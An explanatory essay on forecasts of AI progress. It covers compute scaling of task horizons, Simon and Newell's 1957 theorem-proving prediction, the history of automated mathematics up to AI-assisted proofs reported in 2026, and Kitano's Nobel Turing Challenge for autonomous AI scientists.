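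The theory also implies a power law between compute and the time horizon, which would appear as a straight line on logarithmic scales. To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A common slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for how well each model balanced size and data. However, the test used only 30 data points, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

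The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away would take 48 months instead of 42, while one ten doublings away would take 104 months instead of 70.

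Researchers may contribute more to AI progress than the model allows. In an extension of the model, Whitfill and colleagues let human labour, as well as experiments, contribute to algorithmic progress. In that version, if companies kept hiring researchers at the old rate while compute growth slowed, growth in the time horizon would slow less. AI systems that do research could further weaken the link between compute and AI progress. The forecast explicitly excludes the possibility that such systems speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

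The derivation also assumes that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 cast doubt on the assumption about the time horizon. If compute growth did not also speed up, something else made AI improve faster, and the projected delays could be too long. The move to reasoning models is an obvious possible cause, but a single change of method might raise the pace only temporarily. The expected slowdown in compute growth has not begun, so its effect on the time horizon remains untested.

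## The 1957 forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to grade because people disagree about what would fulfil them, but an older forecast named a specific achievement. In November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He and Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, published the speech in 1958. It contained four ten-year forecasts, according to AGIRecord, a website that scores AI predictions. One of the others was that a computer would become world chess champion.

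### The Logic Theorist and its limits

Simon and Newell already had a program that proved theorems. They conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the National Academies Press's *Allen Newell*, and developed it with J. C. Shaw of RAND. It worked in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and reasoned backwards. To prove B, for example, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It chose its steps using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success.

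The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Fandom credits it with finding more elegant proofs for some of them. Its creators submitted an article listing the program as a co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic was apparently unwilling to publish it, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

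In their 1958 paper, Simon and Newell wrote that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected the range of problems these machines could handle to grow until it matched the range of the human mind. Their confidence fits how they understood their program, the Logic Theorist. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would identify the processes people use to solve problems and the mechanisms behind them. If the Logic Theorist already contained those processes, harder theorems might need only more of the same processes.

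But the program's success was weak evidence for the forecast. A simple table is enough to check any statement in the propositional calculus. With three variables, each true or false, there are only 2³ = 8 cases. By 1960, the logician Hao Wang had a program that proved all of the book's propositional theorems in minutes with a systematic procedure. No such table exists for statements about infinitely many numbers. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide every statement in the richer logic that most mathematics needs. People had also already stated and proved every theorem on the Logic Theorist's list.

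By the end of 1967, no computer had discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians considered important, so the forecast failed.

One reason the forecast failed is that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and a computer a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time. Narrowing the choice to three plausible steps at each point helps far more, because it leaves only 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Faster hardware alone could therefore do little to make the forecast come true.

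Simon and Newell also left "important" and "discover" undefined. "Discover" could mean proving a statement that a person supplied, or finding the statement as well. Whether the forecast later came true depends partly on these definitions.

### Partial successes from 1976 to 2023

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample. The second part took a computer over a thousand hours. The theorem was certainly important, but people had posed the problem in 1852, and Appel and Haken had designed the proof and used the computer to check cases.

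By contrast, Douglas Lenat's program AM, also from 1976, proposed concepts and conjectures but proved nothing. It started from about a hundred elementary concepts and used some 250 heuristics to create new ones and look for patterns among them. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), which mathematicians already knew.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's written account did not match what his program AM did, which made it hard to tell how much of the discovery came from general heuristics. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp, in which small changes to a program often produce meaningful mathematics. For example, removing part of a test for whether two lists are equal can leave a test for whether they have the same length, which is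 close to the idea of number. AM stopped producing interesting ideas once it moved beyond concepts that were easy to express in Lisp.

The Robbins conjecture is a stronger candidate. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether a short equation, together with the usual rules for reordering and regrouping sums, captures all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

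If + means "or" and n means "not", the left side reduces to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is x, so the equation holds in Boolean algebra. The difficult question was whether every system that obeys the equation must be a Boolean algebra. Steve Winker had shown that proving a weaker-looking condition would be enough, and in 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that condition after a search of about eight days. People chose the question and narrowed what had to be proved, but the program found the proof they had been unable to find. The problem was well known among logicians, though little else in mathematics depended on the answer.

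Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, combined a language model with an automatic scorer. The model wrote short programs that built mathematical objects, the scorer rated the results, and the model revised the best programs. One problem was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The result was new mathematics, but people had chosen the problem and written the scorer. The method also works only where a computer can score an attempt quickly, which is seldom possible for a proof.

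### New results in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to resolve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) describes several of these results and a more controlled test, First Proof. Its organisers gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, so that the systems could not simply reproduce published solutions. Independent expert referees accepted solutions to seven of the problems. Ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%. A referee's acceptance also doesn't mean that a result is important.

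The unit-distance problem is better known. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample (Alon and colleagues, cited by Jin and colleagues), which doesn't by itself determine how fast the maximum grows.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is that a map made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a non-zero constant. For instance, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse is (u, v) → (u − v², v). One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant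 and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which is much easier than verifying a long proof. The counterexample extends to higher dimensions by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged, but it does not resolve the two-dimensional case.

In August, Anthropic reported a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The inputs for which the function equals zero are called its zeros, and the trivial ones are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic says an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

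Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. After its first 650 ideas failed, he told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies tested ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going".

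The proof combines earlier work by several mathematicians with an inequality about a quadratic form, an expression that can be positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros on the line contribute positive directions, and zeros off it contribute negative ones. The simplest inequality of this type gives a minimum for how many numbers in a list are positive, using only their sum and the sum of their squares. If the sum S is positive and the squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of the numbers must be positive. For example, if the sum is 6 and the squares add up to 12, at least 36/12 = 3 of them are positive.

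This result is unusually well confirmed for one that is a few weeks old. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, checked the argument, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude also worked with an employee on a version in Lean, software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a later, independent proof reached the same bounds by a different method.

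It also fits the word "discover" better than most of the other candidates. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the model instead found and proved a different statement. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of an incompressible fluid:

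∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

Clay's official description has four versions. A and B require a proof that smooth motion without an outside force always continues. C and D require an example that breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force. If the force didn't have to be smooth, the problem would be easy, because one could choose any velocity that becomes infinite and solve the equation for the force that produces it. That force would usually become infinite too. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration,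 pressure and viscosity all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. This establishes C and D, but not whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem and made several decisions that affected the outcome. They gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, which would lead to either a proof or a disproof. After about 100 agents had resolved a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the other groups.

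The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, more than 4,000 times the 31 million that Claude used for its zeta result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

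The central idea came largely from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blowups for a related equation by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The layers' combined force was too rough to meet Clay's conditions, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two men were the heroes of the story.

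A second dispute concerns more recent work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent about a year extending this approach with the help of Claude and Codex. Just before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof of blowup for fluids without viscosity under a smooth force. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started its run after hearing of their progress. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge kept in Codex, and that he got no answer about training.

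OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method resembled the pair's, while its method for fluids without viscosity was completely different. This could reflect influence, or two groups building on the same published papers. In either case, the rumour probably helped, since it suggested where using a lot of computing might produce results.

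Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules for awarding the prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The formal result therefore still looks sound, but the Lean check does not verify the 166 pages that mathematicians have been trying to understand.

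### Hundreds of manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of further manuscripts from an unreleased model. Mehta counts 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, while other reports gave 722. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors, so the total is only a count of claimed results.

OpenAI announced three larger results on 26 October, and Alpöge announced two more on 20 November, one with Claude and the other with Buckmaster.

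| Claimed result | Checks so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Lean version; OpenAI has published the proof | Experts are still working out what it means |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean version; three outside computer scientists lead the review | Whether practical problems become easier |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Lean version; five physicists checked its statement | The written proof is unpublished |
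| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean version; the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it | Nobody has read the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | None from outside the team | A data file for a key step is missing |

The Kakeya conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. OpenAI's proof covers a broader conjecture about how waves concentrate, which implies the Kakeya conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* notes that disproving the hypothesis does not automatically provide faster algorithms for all the practical tasks it affects.

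Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Clay's problem asks for proof that the theory rests on consistent mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI's result covers only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the result builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's description, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is far off because the AI has no comparable work to build on.

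His explanation also fits the zeta and Navier–Stokes results. In all three cases, people had developed much of the approach, and AI did more technical work than they had managed and sometimes supplied a missing idea. This suggests that AI can complete existing research programmes, but it does not show how well AI can start one.

The Riemann hypothesis may be harder to fit this pattern, because mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well enough to trace where its ideas came from. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, directing the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and said he was presenting the argument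 before mastering the mathematics around it.

His collaboration with Claude produced over 250,000 pages, which he has not released. He did publish 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about eight years to read at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day. As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

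### What Lean certifies

Mathematicians had struggled to check huge proofs long before language models. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts.

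Lean divides this work between two components. A large one translates what a person or an AI system writes into a minimal formal language. A small one, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, if the proof already contains "A implies B" and "A", the kernel accepts "B". The kernel normally rejects a wrong step no matter how the author found the proof, so a language model's tendency to make mistakes matters much less.

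The kernel can contain bugs, though. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to share the same bug.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposed four questions for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to Alpöge's proof:

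1. Is the formal statement correct? Alpöge used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's definition and found an exact match.
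4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. For two of these checkers, the developers have also proved formally, taking set theory for granted, that no false proof can pass.

The first question needs human judgement because a small mistake in a statement can make it trivial. If someone accidentally wrote a theorem about every number that is both greater and less than one, Lean would correctly accept a proof immediately, since no such number exists, but the theorem would be worthless. The Riemann hypothesis is relatively safe from such errors because its definition fits on one line. A long statement with many new definitions has more room for them, which is why the five physicists concentrated on the statement of the Yang–Mills result.

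Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, that shows only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. It doesn't show whether the theorem is new or important, who had the ideas, or whether an accompanying paper contains the same argument. Formalisation can also check a theorem that has already been proved. For example, Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic announced the result in September and described the verification as the new part.

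The result on the Riemann hypothesis now seems very unlikely to be false. According to Xataka, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran independent checks, put the chance of something strange at "approximately zero". The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what mathematicians can learn from the proof.

### When did the forecast come true?

Depending on how one reads Simon and Newell's forecast, it came true between 9 and 59 years late.

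| What the computer must do | First candidate | Years after 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out an essential part of proving an important theorem | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 9 |
| Find a proof that settles a known open problem | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 29 |
| Find a proof that settles a major open problem | Unit-distance counterexample, 2026 | 59 |
| Find both an important new statement and its proof | Zeta zeros, 2026 | 59 |

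The first reading is too generous, since Simon predicted that the computer itself would discover and prove the theorem. The second is defensible if a famous puzzle counts as important. On the two stricter readings, the forecast came true only in 2026, and even then people started the searches and often directed them. A reader who requires a machine to choose its own field and questions without a prompt could still say the forecast hasn't come true.

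Simon and Newell were right that computers would eventually prove an important theorem, but their evidence gave them no good way to estimate when. The systems that succeeded learned from human writing rather than relying on a few hand-written heuristics. Like the Logic Theorist, though, they avoided searching everything by focusing on promising steps.

### Mathematicians' objections

On 11 September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. They called the practice "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community" (quoted in Gusev and Bernal Neira) and urged mathematicians, companies and society to address it. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, from the same year, called for transparency.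 According to Jin and colleagues, its signatories wanted to preserve the norms of verification, attribution, openness and human responsibility.

Quanta Magazine reported that in the autumn Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers he and Alpöge had rushed out, saying it could "only be described as AI slop". At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised the companies for releasing papers that people could barely follow while keeping other results secret. Buzzard said the companies were doing only one part of the job. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over Navier–Stokes as a test of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work. If they can't, mathematicians may have to choose between using the best tools and keeping their ideas private.

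OpenAI responded by announcing an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise on how it assesses and communicates results. The Yang–Mills case shows the limits of outside review. The five physicists published the Lean code, about a million lines, so outsiders can check the theorem. They can't study the explanation, because OpenAI's 1,147-page written proof remained private even after the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint quotes the physicists as admitting that they "do not claim to fully understand" that proof.

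Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements, but do not think that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can now do this, so it will happen whether or not mathematicians approve, and institutions should focus on adapting. Their own experiment partly supports this argument. They gave publicly available agents a topic, tools and an instruction to make progress, and within weeks had more research notes and draft papers than they could review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months.

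This is a good argument that a boycott of famous problems wouldn't work. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the companies, because few people can run 10,000 agents on an unreleased model, and the companies could publish their proofs and records sooner. It also doesn't address priority. Under the usual rules, the first person to publish gets most of the credit, which rewards a company for spending heavily on the last step of someone else's research programme.

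Another objection is that a proof nobody understands gives mathematicians little of what they want from a proof. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians are divided over the proof's worth. It quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who defends the reliability of computer checking and calls the computer "way pickier than I am". Reliable checking supports only the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, but that is valuable in itself because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and are now better supported. To understand the ideas behind the proof, mathematicians need shorter explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the computer checks, has already released a draft of one.

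## The forecast of a Nobel-level discovery by a machine

The best-known forecast about AI in the natural sciences is that by 2050 an AI system will make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, with little human help. Even a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't fulfil it, because there is no Nobel prize in mathematics. In a laboratory science, a machine can contribute at four steps: choosing the question, forming a hypothesis, running the experiments and interpreting the results. By 2009 one robot could do the last three in a narrow field, but people have nearly always chosen the question.

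### Kitano's challenge

The biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who heads Sony AI, helped found RoboCup, a contest that aims to produce robots able to beat the human World Cup winners at football by 2050. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), he proposed a similar challenge for biomedical research but set no date. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he extended the goal to other sciences and asked for AI scientists that "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

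The challenge requires a system to do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. The system must also choose its research topics strategically and explain the methods and reasoning behind its discoveries, along with their value, uses and social effects. Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries, so a single one would not be enough.

The Nobel Prize is only a symbol here. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) describes the challenge as offering a prize for a successful machine, but Kitano's paper offers none. The Nobel committees can't honour a machine under current rules, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once a Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human. He points out that nobody has met Satoshi Nakamoto,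 the inventor of Bitcoin, and that a developer could give an AI system a similar false identity. The Alan Turing Institute's version, which the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024) quotes, requires only systems "capable of making Nobel quality scientific discoveries".

Kitano's goal is for some of AI's discoveries to be of Nobel quality. Achieving it would not mean that machines produce most new scientific knowledge, and Kitano says it doesn't imply that AI will make all major discoveries.

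*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a similar "Nobel-Turing Test", in which the AI must find an important gap in knowledge, form a hypothesis that isn't obvious and design a new experimental method. But it also lets a team of people and AI agents take the test. That makes the test much easier to pass, because it is hard to say how much the AI must contribute to distinguish the team from an ordinary laboratory using good software.

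### How much autonomy is enough?

King, an organiser of the challenge as well as Adam's builder, divides scientific autonomy into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches that someone requests | All the scientific work |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, which may include proposing hypotheses | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly |
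| 3 | Repeated cycles of experiment and analysis | Set the question and the permitted actions |
| 4 | A research programme, including its smaller questions | Set broad goals, resources and ethical limits |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process |

Kitano requires the system to choose its topics, which rules out level 3, but "highly autonomous" could mean level 4 or level 5. At level 4, a company could tell a system to study ageing and let it decide which cells or genes to investigate. Level 4 is probably the fairer reading, because Kitano doubts that a system can be completely autonomous while its owner's intentions influence it.

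### Hypotheses that people would never try

Kitano begins his case for machine scientists with human limits. Biomedical researchers publish over a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read, and the papers often leave out details. He cites a sentence reporting that the protein Msn5 exports a molecular complex from the cell's nucleus, without specifying where the complex goes or whether every form of it leaves. Human readers fill such gaps from their own knowledge, and may do so differently.

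Many scientists told Kitano that discovery depends on asking the right question, which a machine might lack the intuition to do. His main argument in reply is that the right question matters so much because careers are short and budgets are limited. If a machine could test hypotheses cheaply enough, it could also search among those that look unpromising, and intuition would matter less.

This could help with what he calls the horizon problem. Suppose a major discovery depends on three earlier results, each of which looks worthless on its own. Researchers who pursue only promising ideas will never find the first result. A machine that explores without regard to apparent importance might find all three.

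Like Sutton, Kitano points to chess and Go, where computing power and learning beat methods that relied on human knowledge. He acknowledges that science differs from games because the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing a hypothesis can require a slow and expensive experiment.

One of Kitano's examples shows how much testing a discovery could require. Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an ordinary cell back into a stem cell. He started with 24 candidates, which can form 10,626 sets of four. A robotic laboratory could test them all. But if it started with all of a mammal's roughly 20,000 genes, there would be about 6.7 × 10¹⁵ sets, and testing them at a million experiments a day would take 18 million years. Yamanaka's choice of candidates was therefore a large part of the discovery, and a machine would have to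 make a similar choice. Kitano calls the question of how to sample the possible hypotheses one of the most important areas of research.

Testing many unlikely hypotheses also produces many false positives. Suppose a laboratory tests a million hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each test accepts 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, and the laboratory retests whatever passes.

| Round | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share that are true |
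|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 87% |

The three extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of experiments, so false positives don't refute Kitano's argument. But the calculation holds only if errors are independent. If the analysis software misreads the same sample in the same way every time, repeating the test won't reveal the error.

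*Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) suggests that comparing machines with human scientists may be misleading, since machines can search larger spaces and use more existing data. Their discoveries may therefore be of a different kind. That supports Kitano's hope for an alternative form of science, but it also makes "Nobel-quality" harder to judge, because the Nobel committees reward discoveries whose importance people already recognise.

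### Predictions of an earlier date

In October 2025, Nature published an article on the challenge, which Scientific American reprinted as *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* The article quotes King as saying that AI systems will almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel prizes, and that the question is "if it will take 50 years or 10". Sam Rodriques, who heads the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". Semafor's report the next day included King's range but not Rodriques's date.

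King's range includes dates well after 2050. In the Robohub interview *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, he said that AI was not close to generating research questions and directing research by itself. His 2026 survey, however, describes progress as ahead of schedule. That claim is hard to check because Kitano's paper gives no intermediate dates.

The same Nature article reported that Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents on scientific work. The agents completed individual tasks about 70% of the time, but they completed only 1% of projects that ran from an idea through an experiment to a full report.

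These two figures are compatible. If a project has 13 independent steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, about 1% of attempts (0.7¹³) succeed. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, about half of attempts would. Real steps aren't independent, and agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. Still, the calculation suggests that a low success rate on whole projects can rise quickly, so a result from 2025 is weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2030.

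Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised a different objection, arguing that systems that know the world only through data will struggle to pose fresh questions. He compared talk of machines making Nobel-worthy discoveries on their own to hype. Making agents more reliable would not resolve his objection, since an agent can carry out every step of a dull project perfectly.

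In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and the public on whether AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV, 91% of the 1,334 staff polled expected it to. The polling company Morning Consult put the question to 10,980 American adults, and 39% did. In September, the share was 44% in a second public poll of 7,613 adults.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the five-point rise, because simple random samples of these sizes have margins of error of only about one point. The change might reflect that month's news about AI and mathematics, but the polls don't show why people answered as they did.

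The gap between staff and public is harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff use the most capable models every day and may see evidence that outsiders lack. They also chose to work at an AI company, and many probably stand to gain if its products succeed. Anthropic ran the internal poll, published the comparison and sells the AI system it concerns. The 1,334 staff in the poll share information and read the same internal reports, so their judgements aren't fully independent.

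The staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected it to do 28% of theirs. Software developers could be right about their own field and still misjudge biology. The question, as NDTV reports it, also doesn't specify how much human help a "Nobel-level discovery" by AI could involve, so someone who thinks AlphaFold already qualifies could answer yes without expecting a machine that meets Kitano's requirements.

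Nobel laureates also disagree in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026). The biologist Michael Levitt predicts that machines will carry out all experiments within ten years, with graduate students designing them at computers. Craig Mello thinks AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people. The chemist Omar Yaghi is enthusiastic about using AI but doesn't expect that, in his lifetime, it will matter more than the people involved in prizewinning research.

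### From DENDRAL to robot scientists

Machines began forming scientific hypotheses in the 1960s. DENDRAL, a Stanford University program, worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, contain the same atoms but break into different fragments. DENDRAL searched possible structures using rules that chemists had supplied, and a later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. People chose the samples and ran the instrument.

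Herbert Simon, Patrick Langley and others later developed BACON, a program that looked for equations in numerical data. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. The table applies this method to the planets, with distance from the Sun (D) and orbital period (P) measured relative to the Earth's.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
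|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the method tries D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the method multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the method multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. The search takes only three steps because someone has already chosen the two relevant quantities and measured them accurately.

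Adam, King's yeast robot, also ran its own experiments. It looked for the genes that produce "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe an organism has but whose genes they haven't identified. Adam could grow yeast strains that each lacked one gene and check whether their growth matched a hypothesis.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a certain gene has a 50% chance of producing the enzyme. If it does, a strain without the gene will grow slowly 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 20% of the time. After the robot observes slow growth, the probability that the gene produces the enzyme rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

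King credits the robot Adam with making discoveries on its own, but Kitano calls it highly automated rather than autonomous, because people designed its problem and its whole process in detail. They disagree more about the word "autonomous" than about what the robot did. Adam fits level 3 in King's own scheme, since it completed the cycle of hypothesis and experiment within limits set by people. Kitano also described its discoveries as moderate.

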